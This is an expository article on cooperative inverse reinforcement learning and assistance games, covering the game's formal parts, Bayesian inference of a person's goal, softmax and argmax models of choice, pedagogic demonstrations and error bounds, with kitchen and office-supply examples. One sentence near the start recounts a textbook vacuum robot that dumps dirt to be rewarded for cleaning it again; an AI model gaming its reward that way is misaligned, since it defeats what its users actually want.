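# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the argmax approximation to human and robot action selection

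## A robot that learns what a person wants from what she does

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a robot that works for a person without knowing in advance what she wants. The model is a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, determined by the person's preferences. Only the person knows those preferences, so the robot has to infer them from her actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the game as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to get a machine to pursue what its users actually want. "Robot" here means any AI system, with or without a body. Recent papers mostly call the model an assistance game.

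Solving the game also requires a model of how each player picks an action. A full model assigns a probability to every available action. The argmax approximation simplifies this by keeping only the most probable action, which is usually the one with the highest value, and assuming the player will take it. "Argmax" is the operation that returns the option with the highest score.

### Two flaws in learning by watching

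In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Writing the rule is harder than it looks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, so it does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again indefinitely.

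Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, so nobody has to write one by hand. It assumes that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Usually many reward functions explain the same behaviour, so an IRL method either selects one by a further criterion or keeps a probability distribution over all of them.

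Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the idea that a robot can solve value alignment by watching a person, learning her reward function and acting on it. The first is that a robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, and if it adopts their reward function as its own, it will want coffee too. This is easy to fix. The robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and learning only improves its estimate of what that reward is.

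The second, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, and efficient behaviour can teach the robot too little. Someone who quickly makes herself a cup of coffee doesn't show the robot where she keeps the spare beans or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. She might do better to slow down and explain, and the robot might do better to ask what a button is for. Standard IRL allows none of this, because the robot only watches and the person behaves as though nobody were watching. CIRL drops both assumptions, so a person in the game may benefit from teaching the robot.

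### The game, item by item

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an example in which a human player H and a robot player R prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. H wants either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes). She cannot tell R which one, a restriction that represents the difficulty people have in specifying what they want. At every step, each player prepares one unit of one ingredient, or nothing.

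A CIRL game consists of the following parts.

- S, the set of world states. A state in the kitchen is a count of the ingredients prepared so far. Both players see it.
- Two sets of actions, one for H and one for R. They happen to be the same in the kitchen, though in general a robot can do things a person can't, and the reverse.
- T, the transition distribution, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the two actions. Earlier history plays no part in it, and this is what makes the game a "Markov" game.
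- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. A reward parameter θ (theta) encodes what H wants, here sandwich or soup. It stays fixed for the whole game, and only H observes it.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the shared reward function. It turns a state, a pair of actions and a value of θ into a number. The kitchen pays 1 for the right meal and 0 otherwise.
- P₀, the prior: a probability distribution over the starting state and θ. Both players know it.
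- γ (gamma), the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from the start counts for γ to the power t of its face value, so with γ below 1 a late meal is worth less than an early one.

Suppose the draw from the prior gives an empty counter and soup as the meal H wants. H sees both, while R sees the counter and knows only that sandwich and soup were equally likely. In the first step, H prepares tomatoes while R prepares bread, which both recipes need. The reward for this step is 0 because there is no meal yet. The counter now holds one unit of tomatoes and one of bread, and each player has seen what the other did. H's choice of tomatoes gives R good reason to suspect soup. If R adds meat in the second step while H adds more tomatoes, the soup is ready and both players receive the reward.

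R "receives" the reward at every step, but the formal definition lets R's choices depend only on past states and actions. R therefore can't use the reward to find out what H wants, and learns about θ only from her behaviour.

A policy is a complete plan for choosing actions. R's policy maps the history of states and actions to an action, and H's policy does the same with θ as an extra input. The best pair of policies has the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over the prior.

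Later papers vary the details. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), H moves first at each step and R sees her move before it replies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies players who interact repeatedly, and compares their total reward with what the best joint policies in hindsight would have earned. In all of these versions, one player is informed and the other can learn only from her actions.

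### How the robot revises its belief

R's belief b is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. It starts at the prior. After H takes an action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · P(a | s, b, θ) / Σ b(θ′) · P(a | s, b, θ′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible values θ′ and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The next state gives R no further information about θ, because the transition distribution does not depend on θ once both actions are known. Over several steps, R multiplies its prior by one factor P(a | s, b, θ) for each action it has seen.

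That factor is the likelihood, the probability that H would take this action if θ were what she wanted. R needs a likelihood for every candidate θ, including the false ones. Taking tomatoes is evidence that H wants soup only to the extent that she would have left them alone if she wanted a sandwich. These likelihoods come from H's policy, which is not in the list of parts above. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress that R's belief update depends on her whole policy, not just on the action she took. A robot designer who does not know that policy has to use a model of human choice instead.

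### Q-values, argmax and softmax

Most such models start from Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward to expect from taking it now and continuing as planned afterwards. For a single decision-maker, Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, writes it as a recursion:

Q(s, a) = U(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

U(s, a) is the immediate reward, the sum runs over possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′. If the decision-maker acts optimally from then on, V(s′) is the largest Q-value of any action in s′.

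The argmax rule picks the action with the largest Q-value:

a* = argmax Q(s, a), taken over the available actions a

The softmax rule, or Boltzmann choice, spreads probability over all the actions and gives the better ones more of it:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ))

β (beta) is the rationality coefficient. Suppose H wants a sandwich, and give her three actions the Q-values 3 for bread, 2 for meat and 0 for tomatoes. (These numbers are invented for the arithmetic and do not follow from the kitchen's actual rewards.) With β = 1 the three exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1. They add up to 28.5, and dividing each by that total gives the softmax probabilities.

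| Action | Q-value | Softmax, β = 0 | Softmax, β = 1 | Softmax, β = 5 | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 3 | 33.3% | 70.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Meat | 2 | 33.3% | 26.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Tomatoes | 0 | 33.3% | 3.5% | below 0.001% | 0% |

At β = 0, she chooses every action with equal probability. As β grows, she becomes more likely to choose the best action, and in the limit softmax becomes argmax. If several actions tie for best, the limit splits the probability equally among them, whereas argmax alone needs a tie-breaking rule.

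The probability of each choice depends only on the differences between Q-values. The odds of bread against meat are exp(β · (3 − 2)), and adding ten to all three values would not change them. But doubling every Q-value has the same effect as doubling β, so we can infer little from β about how careful a person is without knowing the units of the reward.

The choice of rule affects what R learns. Suppose the Q-values for an H who wants soup are 3 for tomatoes, 2 for meat and 2 for bread. With β = 1, softmax gives her a 57.6% chance of preparing tomatoes and a 21.2% chance for each of the others. An H who wants a sandwich prepares bread with probability 0.705. If R starts with even odds on soup and a sandwich and sees H prepare bread, its belief in a sandwich rises to 0.705 / (0.705 + 0.212), or about 77%. If she had prepared tomatoes, its belief in soup would have risen to 94%. Meat would have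 changed its belief very little, leaving a sandwich at 55%.

If the slice of bread is the same but the assumed β is 5, R's belief rises from 50% to more than 99%. Under argmax it rises to 100%, and at β = 0 it stays at 50%. H does the same thing in each case, so the difference in R's confidence comes entirely from the model of her that R's designer chose.

### When the person is part of the environment

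A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of one agent acting in a world it can see. It has states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent can't see some or all of the state. At each step it gets an observation whose probability depends on the hidden state, and it has to act on what it can infer from its observations.

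A plan in a POMDP therefore branches. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the kitchen robot first prepares meat. If H responds with bread, it prepares a second slice; if she responds with tomatoes, it prepares more tomatoes; if she also prepares meat, it does nothing. The number of such plans grows exponentially with their length. The problem is manageable only because of the classic result that an optimal agent can discard its history and act on its belief alone, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything it has seen.

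Before CIRL, researchers had already used this framework to model helping a person with an unknown goal. An early conference paper by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, treated assistance as a POMDP whose hidden state is the person's goal. In the longer journal article of the same title, Fern and colleagues (2014) define a "hidden-goal MDP". A person draws a goal, such as opening a particular folder on her computer, from a finite set. The assistant sees the state of the world and her actions but not the goal. The two take turns acting, and all rewards are defined from her point of view.

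The hidden-goal MDP already has much of CIRL, including the shared objective and the single hidden quantity that never changes during an episode. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which is about solving larger assistance games, accordingly credits both groups with introducing the framework. The two models differ in how they represent the person. A hidden-goal MDP is defined partly by her policy, a fixed table of probabilities for her actions given the current state and her goal. Fern and colleagues do not require those probabilities to be optimal. Her actions can be erratic, but they can't depend on what the assistant believes, so she is effectively part of the environment.

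CIRL makes the person, H, a player in the same game as the robot, R. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as the crucial difference, since a person whose behaviour is fixed in advance has no reason to teach. But if H takes R's belief and future responses into account, her actions depend on R's plan, which depends in turn on how she acts. R's problem is then no longer a POMDP, because a POMDP requires fixed observation probabilities.

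### The imagined coordinator

Cooperative games in which each player holds private information are extremely hard to solve in general. Each player may have to track what the others have seen, and so form beliefs about their beliefs. The computation can grow doubly exponentially.

CIRL avoids the worst of this difficulty with an idea from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) replaces the separate controllers with one imagined coordinator who knows only what all of them know. The right action for a controller may depend on something only that controller has seen, so the coordinator gives it a rule that maps its private information to an action.

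In the kitchen, the coordinator sees the counter and all past actions but doesn't know which meal H wants. R has no private information, so its instruction is a single action, to prepare bread. H's instruction has to cover both meals, so the coordinator tells her to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup. H follows the part that matches the meal she wants. The coordinator observes her action, updates the probabilities of sandwich and soup, and issues the next pair of instructions.

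This is a POMDP with one decision-maker. Its hidden state is the world state together with θ, its actions are the paired instructions, and its observations are H's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for any pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same reward. After a given history, H's policy specifies an action for each θ, and the coordinator can give H this mapping as a rule. R's policy uses only public information, so the coordinator can compute R's action directly. Conversely, H and R can match any coordinator policy by each simulating the coordinator and carrying out their own half of the instructions.

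It follows that R needs to remember only its belief about θ. The coordinator and R have seen the same things, so they hold the same belief. By the classic result on POMDPs, the coordinator can choose the best instructions using only that belief and the current state. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which R chooses its action using the state and its belief, and H chooses hers using the state, R's belief and θ. H can work out R's belief because she knows the prior and has seen the same states and actions.

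The reduced problem is still hard because the number of rules the coordinator can give H grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. *AssistanceZero* describes earlier work as limited to small problems, with around ten or fewer reward parameters.

Another limitation is that the coordinator's optimal pair is the best that H and R could do if they agreed on everything before H learned θ. Nobody can program a person to follow her half of such an agreement, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Hadfield-Menell also notes that a game can have several optimal pairs in which the robot reads the same human action in opposite ways. If the robot follows one of these pairs and the person follows another, the robot will draw exactly the wrong conclusion from a sensible action.

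The coordinator's rule also specifies a single action for each θ. A person who follows it never hesitates between bread and meat and never makes a mistake, so the robot has no range of likely actions to model. Malik and colleagues note that the robot policy from the reduction is therefore optimal only if H always picks the optimal action, which they call an unrealistic assumption about people.

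## Why the person may teach instead of simply doing the task well

H's best action depends partly on what R will learn from it. An action that gives slightly less reward now can lead to more reward overall if it teaches R to serve her better afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this in the apprenticeship game, a simple kind of CIRL game with two phases. H and R take turns in the learning phase, and R acts alone in the deployment phase.

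### Paperclips and staples

In the paper's example, H needs office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. R starts with a uniform prior over θ. H acts once, then R acts once, and the game ends.

H can make two items, so her options, written as (paperclips, staples), are (0,2), (1,1) and (2,0). R can make far more, and its options are (0,90), (50,50) and (90,0).

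An expert demonstration is the action that gives the most reward on H's turn, regardless of what R may learn from it. At θ = 0.49, making two staples gives a reward of 1.02, making one of each gives 1, and making two paperclips gives 0.98, so the expert makes two staples. She does the same for every θ below 0.5 and makes two paperclips for every θ above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 all three actions tie, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have her make one of each.

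Suppose R assumes that H is this expert. When R sees (0,2), its belief about θ becomes uniform between 0 and 0.5. R will learn nothing more, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should then act as though θ equalled its average under that belief, which is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so R makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, R responds to (2,0) with 90 paperclips. The expert makes one of each only when θ is 0.5, so R responds to (1,1) with 50 of each.

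H can work out these replies before she acts. At θ = 0.49 her options come to this:

| H's action | Reward on H's turn | R's reply | Reward on R's turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2) | 1.02 | (0,90) | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| (1,1) | 1.00 | (50,50) | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| (2,0) | 0.98 | (90,0) | 44.10 | 45.08 |

If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on R's. If R had known θ from the start, they could have earned 51.02 together, so R's ignorance reduces their total by only the 0.02 she gives up to send the signal.

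The same comparison works for any θ. H's three actions lead to 92 staples, 51 of each item, or 92 paperclips, worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ respectively. Making one of each is at least as good as making staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92 (about 0.446). It is at least as good as making paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, or θ ≤ 51/92 (about 0.554). Between those values, H's best action is (1,1). If R knew θ, it would make fifty of each over a slightly wider range, from 4/9 to 5/9 (about 0.444 to 0.556). Near the ends of that range, H would lose more on her own turn by making one of each than she would gain from R's improved output.

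H still follows the argmax rule, but she compares different values than the expert does. The expert compares 1.02 with 1, and H compares 46.92 with 51.

### What the example proves

A best response is the policy that earns the most reward against a fixed policy of the other player. The example proves the theorem that, in some apprenticeship games, the expert policy is not H's best response when R learns by IRL and assumes H is an expert. In those games, H can earn more reward by deviating from the expert policy.

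Once H changes her policy to make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, R's best replies are still staples to (0,2), paperclips to (2,0) and fifty of each to (1,1). Each policy is then a best response to the other, which Hadfield-Menell calls a pedagogic equilibrium. If R still assumes H is an expert, it will infer from (1,1) that θ is exactly 0.5, which is usually false, but it will still make the right supplies.

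The theorem establishes only that such games exist, and in this one the average gain is small. H departs from the expert policy for about 11% of the possible values of θ, and she never gains more than 5 by doing so. The total, averaged over the prior, rises from 69 to about 69.27. The example shows that expert behaviour isn't always best, but not how much teaching helps in practice.

It also does not settle which of several possible equilibria the players should follow. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), which combines the CIRL game with a model of human decision-making from cognitive science, raises this problem too. In the office game, H could make two paperclips to ask for staples and two staples to ask for paperclips. If R read her actions that way, neither player could do better by changing policy alone, although together they would earn slightly less than under the natural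 reading.

Some IRL methods assume that H chooses by softmax instead of argmax, which "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" treats as a variation on the expert assumption. In the paper's example, a noisy expert sometimes makes one paperclip and one staple by accident, but she is no more likely to do so because R would learn from it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users of systems that learn from demonstrations to give ones that help the robot learn quickly, and they warn designers that wrong assumptions about users are a familiar source of software bugs.

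### Choosing a demonstration

The office game is small enough to solve by listing every case. For larger problems where the reward is a weighted sum of features, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an approximate rule for choosing a demonstration. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as how close it is to some landmark. θ is now a list of weights, one per feature. Adding up the features along a path τ gives its feature counts, φ(τ), and the path's reward is φ(τ)·θ.

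Two policies with the same expected feature counts earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. A robot that takes H for an expert can therefore do no better than to match the feature counts it saw in her demonstration. So H should show it counts that are worth matching:

demonstration = argmax [ φ(τ)·θ − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖² ], taken over the possible paths τ

The first term is the reward H earns during the demonstration. The second is a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the feature counts she shows and φ_θ, the counts R would expect from someone with her θ. The number η (eta) sets how much reward she will give up to be informative. At η = 0 the rule produces an ordinary expert demonstration. A better penalty would be the reward R will lose by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value, but calculating that takes a lot of computation.

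Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated navigation task. H steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and R steers for the second half. The reward depends on the distance to several fixed points. Both players know where the points are, but only H knows how good or bad each one is. R learns by maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that H chooses each path with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. This is the softmax rule applied to paths instead of single actions.

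On one map with two areas of high reward, the expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so R learns little besides where the maximum is. The instructive demonstration visits both areas, and R's estimate of the reward is much closer to the true reward.

The full experiment used 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, with either 3 or 10 features. It had three measures, and lower is better for each. Regret is the reward R loses by acting on its estimate of θ. The KL divergence measures how much the distribution over paths under R's estimate differs from the distribution under the true θ. The third measure is the squared error in the estimate.

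| Features | Demonstration | Regret | KL divergence | Squared error in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 5.53 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 6.2 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 2.4 | 13.3 |

Teaching gave better results on every measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the gap as especially large with ten features, but the difference in regret grows only from 11.1 to 11.8, and the differences on the other two measures shrink. With ten features, teaching barely improves the estimate of θ but still cuts regret by almost three quarters, so the demonstration seems to convey the parts of θ that matter for R's behaviour.

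These results overstate the benefit of teaching for two reasons. The simulated H knows exactly which learning algorithm R uses, which few real users would. Regret, as defined here, measures only R's behaviour, so it leaves out any reward that H gave up during the demonstration.

### A robot that expects to be taught

The learner on the grid benefits from teaching but never suspects that H is doing it. A robot that did suspect it could learn more from the same action. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, separate the cases. A literal human simply pursues the objective, and a literal robot interprets her actions on that assumption. A pedagogic human chooses actions that will inform a literal robot. A pragmatic robot assumes that she is pedagogic. (The word comes from linguistics, where pragmatics is the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means from what she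 chose to say.)

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement but not whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass because that shows the robot that walking there is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden and sees her stay on the pavement. A literal robot assumes she would always do this if the grass were forbidden and half the time if it were allowed, so it concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability two thirds. A pragmatic robot becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher who was free to walk on it would have done so.

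This human loses nothing by teaching, since both routes are equally good for her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make the same point about block-building, where moves that are equally good for someone working alone can signal different things once she considers how the robot will respond.

### Tomatoes for soup, nothing for a sandwich

Malik and colleagues compare the two kinds of pair in the kitchen game. A sandwich needs two portions of bread and one of meat, and soup needs one portion of bread, one of meat and two tomatoes. In both solutions, R begins by preparing meat.

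In the IRL solution, H acts as though she were cooking alone. If she wants soup, she picks her first ingredient at random from all three, and if she wants a sandwich, she picks at random between meat and bread. She therefore starts with bread half the time when she wants a sandwich and a third of the time when she wants soup. If R initially thinks the two meals are equally likely, seeing her prepare bread raises its belief in a sandwich only to 60%. R can be certain only if she starts with tomatoes, which she does just a third of the time when she wants soup.

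In the CIRL solution, H prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. R can then tell which meal she wants after one step. If she prepared tomatoes, the players finish the soup by preparing one unit of bread and another of tomatoes. If she waited, they each prepare a unit of bread to make the sandwich.

Malik and colleagues call the wait pure signalling because someone cooking alone would waste a turn by waiting. It doesn't delay this pair, since a sandwich takes three units and the two players can prepare four in two steps. But waiting is informative only because R expects H to use tomatoes when she wants soup. A literal robot doesn't expect this, and in its model H never waits at the start.

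Malik and colleagues then kept three ingredients and varied the number of recipes. The CIRL solution prepared the right meal every time, while the IRL solution failed up to half the time. They had found a faster algorithm, which let them solve these games exactly. But both players were simulated, and each followed its half of the solution. The comparison also changes H and R together, so it doesn't separate the benefit of H's teaching from the benefit of R expecting it.

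### Do people teach?

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which twelve people cooked with two virtual robots, one trained with CIRL and one with IRL. Each task had three ingredients and two to five possible recipes, and had to be finished in two steps. The robot moved first, and the participant saw its move. Each participant worked with each robot once for each number of recipes.

Across all tasks, the CIRL robot prepared the right meal more often, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08). The robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, and the CIRL robot was clearly better only with five, where each robot had just twelve attempts. Nine of the twelve participants found the CIRL robot easier to work with, and ten preferred it.

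The experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that would only watch. This may have influenced the ratings, and it makes the pilot a poor test of whether people teach without a prompt. Still, many participants described behaving in much the same way with both robots, which hints that they do. One said she chose ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as she could.

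Ten of the twelve participants had technical backgrounds, and ten were men. Malik and colleagues also point out that teaching may be harder in longer tasks. They call the study "very preliminary" in the body of the paper but claim "strong evidence" for CIRL in the appendix. "Very preliminary" is the fairer description, given so few people and trials.

Milli and Dragan use data from a larger experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which sixty people moved through grids of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Depending on its colour, a tile was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. In one condition, participants were rewarded only for their own score. In the other, the experimenters told participants that another person would learn from their route and that this learner's points would add to their own bonus. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours and to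 loop over safe tiles repeatedly.

So people change their behaviour when they have a reason to teach, at least when the learner is another person. But safe tiles carried no penalty, so the detours didn't lower people's own scores. The experiment doesn't show whether people would give up reward to teach, as H does in the office game.

Milli and Dragan model these teachers by adding a bonus to the ordinary reward whenever a move increases a literal robot's belief in the true reward function. The modelled teacher then chooses by softmax, so she favours informative moves but doesn't always make the best one. Milli and Dragan consider it unrealistic to expect a person always to pick the most informative demonstration.

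## Replacing a spread of likely actions with the most probable one

The argmax approximation replaces a probability distribution over actions with the most probable action, so a robot planning around a person no longer has to consider the person's other possible actions.

In *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) study how a teacher chooses examples and a learner interprets them. An appendix on robots has the heading "Single-step argmax approximation", where "single-step" means that the two sides reason about each other only once, instead of repeating the reasoning until their plans settle. Wang and colleagues write that CIRL picks the most probable action instead of drawing one at random. This is too broad, because in their own worked example, which comes from *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, only the robot uses argmax, while the person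 still chooses by softmax.

Under softmax, the most probable action is always the one with the highest Q-value when β is above zero, because the exponential function rises with its argument. The most probable action therefore gives no information about β or the gaps between Q-values. In the earlier example, with Q-values of 3 for bread, 2 for meat and 0 for tomatoes, bread is the most probable action both at β = 5, where its probability is 99.3%, and at β = 0.01, where its probability is 33.8% and H chooses almost at random.

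### How far argmax overstates the person's reward

Suppose H has two actions whose Q-values differ by D. Softmax gives the worse action a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(βD)), and H loses D whenever she takes it. Argmax leaves this loss out, so it overstates her expected value by

error = D / (1 + exp(βD))

For D = 1, the error is 0.269 at β = 1 and 0.0067 at β = 5.

The error is small when D is small, because a mistake loses little value, and also when D is large, because H rarely makes one. With x = βD, the error is (1/β) · x / (1 + eˣ). It is largest where its derivative is zero, which happens when eˣ(x − 1) = 1, or x ≈ 1.278. At that point x / (1 + eˣ) equals x − 1, so the error is at most about 0.28/β. At this maximum, H takes the worse action about 22% of the time.

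A bound for n actions follows from the logarithm of the softmax rule. If Z is the sum in the rule's denominator, then log P(a) = βQ(a) − log Z, and so

Q(a) = (log Z + log P(a)) / β

Averaging both sides over H's choices gives her expected value as (log Z − E) / β. Here E is the entropy, −Σ P(a) log P(a), which measures how widely the probability is spread. Z contains the term exp(β · Q_max) along with other positive terms, so log Z is at least β · Q_max. Therefore

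Q_max − expected Q ≤ E/β ≤ log(n)/β

The last step holds because the entropy of n options is at most log(n), with natural logarithms throughout.

In the bread example at β = 1, H's expected value is 2.635, so argmax overstates it by 0.365, while the bound is 1.10. The bound is loose because the entropy reaches log(n) only when all the Q-values are equal, and in that case the error is zero. With 100 actions, the largest possible error is about 2.63/β, which occurs with one best action and 99 equally bad alternatives, while the bound is 4.61/β.

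Argmax can predict H's behaviour poorly even when its error in her expected value is small. With D = 0.01 and β = 1, it overstates her expected value by only 0.005, yet it gives a probability of 100% to an action that she takes about half the time. This error affects R's belief update, which uses the probabilities of her actions.

### Unlikely modes

The most probable action can still be very unlikely. Suppose H has 100 actions, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0. At β = 1, she takes the best action with probability e / (e + 99), or about 0.027, so she does something else 97% of the time. β would have to reach log(99), about 4.6, for her to take the best action half the time.

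This result depends on how the designer counts actions. If the 99 worthless actions are really one action under 99 names, merging them raises the probability of the best action to 73%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac merge actions this way in their block-building game, treating placements that differ only by moving or turning the whole structure as the same action. Argmax has an advantage here because duplicates don't change which action has the highest value.

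Small chances of deviating also compound over time. If H takes the modal action with probability 0.9 at each step, independently of the other steps, she takes it at all 20 steps with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A robot that commits to the whole predicted sequence will therefore usually be wrong about at least one step. The probability that H has not deviated falls below one half after seven steps, and over 20 steps she deviates twice on average.

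Taking the most probable step each time does not always produce the most probable path. Suppose H goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. The left branch then splits evenly in two, while the right branch continues as a single path. Each left-hand path has a probability of 0.3, so the right-hand path is the most probable, at 0.4. A designer who applies argmax at each step would instead predict a left-hand path.

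### Where argmax can enter

An assistance game has four places where a designer can keep the top option and drop the rest.

| What argmax selects | Status |
|---|---|
| H's action, in R's model of her | Exact for the optimal pair of policies; an assumption about a real person |
| R's own action | Exact, given R's belief and its model of H |
| One value of θ for R to act on | A shortcut |
| R's action, in H's model of it | Exact if R chooses this way and H knows its belief; otherwise an assumption |

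In the best pair of policies, H takes a highest-valued action for every θ, so an argmax model of her is correct when searching for that pair. Malik and colleagues build this model into the game's transition probabilities as a factor that equals 1 for her best action and 0 for all others. For a real person, that factor is an assumption about her rationality. Malik and colleagues show that a designer can replace it with any rule that turns her Q-values into probabilities, including softmax.

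Even a softmax model of H can contain argmax, because her Q-values depend on what she will do later. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) gives an algorithm in which one agent leads by argmax and its partner responds by softmax. The partner's Q-values use the maximum over her own later responses, so she plans as if only her current choice could be a mistake. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, by contrast, H's Q-values average over her future softmax choices, so she allows for later mistakes.

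The difference can be large in a long game. If the other player's policy is fixed and H ranks her actions as though she will always choose the best one later, she loses at most log(n)/β at each step and a discounted total of at most log(n) / (β(1 − γ)). With three actions, β = 5 and γ = 0.9, these bounds are 0.22 for one step and 2.2 for the whole game.

R calculates the expected reward of each of its own actions by averaging over the possible values of θ and H's possible responses, then takes the action with the highest. Argmax does not stand in for a distribution here. If R picked among its actions at random, its expected reward would be a weighted average of those values, which can't be higher than the best of them. R may still choose badly if its belief or its model of H is wrong.

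R takes a shortcut if it picks the most probable θ and acts as though that value were certain. In the office-supplies game, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. If R gives θ = 0.2 a probability of 40%, and θ = 0.7 and θ = 0.8 a probability of 30% each, the most probable value is 0.2, for which R should make 90 staples. But the average is 0.53, so 90 staples are worth only 42.3 in expectation, while 50 of each are worth 50 whatever θ is. The theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on the deployment phase supports using the average. In their grid experiment, though, R acts on a single estimate of θ.

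The same issue arises in H's model of R. In the office game, H treats R's reply to each of her actions as certain. This is not an approximation, because R does choose its best reply and H knows enough to calculate it. A real user may not know what her robot believes or how it will respond.

### Why the best pair never needs randomness

CIRL games always have an optimal pair of policies in which neither player randomises. Suppose a game has finitely many states, actions and steps, and an optimal pair of policies for H and R uses some randomness. Each player could make all the random draws before the game starts and then follow the deterministic policy that results. The original pair's expected reward is an average of the expected rewards of the deterministic pairs that these draws can produce, so at least one of those pairs earns at least as much as the original.

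The same conclusion holds for a game with no final step and γ below 1. The imagined coordinator is a single decision-maker facing a POMDP, so for each state and belief it can issue one best pair of instructions without choosing at random.

The argument depends on H and R sharing a reward. In rock-paper-scissors, a player has to randomise because an opponent would exploit a predictable choice. R has no reason to exploit H, and her predictability helps it interpret her actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore lose no reward by defining a policy as a map from each history to a single action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write that H's optimal strategy is in general stochastic. A stochastic strategy can be optimal, but there is always a deterministic one that does equally well.

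Real people, however, are not deterministic. If H errs with fixed probabilities, R still has a deterministic best policy, but R needs those probabilities to find it. H's mistakes can also depend on R's plan, as they do when she applies softmax to Q-values that include R's replies. In that case, the averaging argument no longer applies to R's policy as a whole, because changing that policy also changes H's.

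### Ties

When H works alone, how she breaks a tie between equally good actions doesn't affect her reward, but it may affect what R learns from watching her. The softmax limit picks uniformly at random among the tied actions, while a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, always picks the same one.

In the kitchen's IRL solution, H chooses uniformly at random among the first ingredients that tie for best, and seeing her prepare bread raises R's belief in a sandwich from 50% to 60%. If she broke ties alphabetically, she would start with bread for either meal, so R's belief would stay at 50%. If she broke ties towards bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup, seeing bread would raise R's belief to 100%. Her Q-values are the same under all three tie-breaking rules.

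Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give the general rule for the uniform draw. As β grows without limit, R rules out every θ for which the observed action is not among the best. It weights each remaining θ by its prior probability divided by the number of actions that tie for best under it. An action is therefore weaker evidence for a goal if many other actions would have served that goal equally well.

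Ties can also reduce reward when the players move at the same time. Suppose both know that H wants a sandwich, and it still needs one unit of bread and one of meat. If each player picks one of those ingredients uniformly at random, they pick the same one half the time and spoil the sandwich. If both break ties alphabetically, they both prepare bread and always spoil it. They always succeed if they have agreed that H prepares bread and R prepares meat. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* avoids the problem for R by assuming either that R's best action is unique or that a clear rule settles ties.

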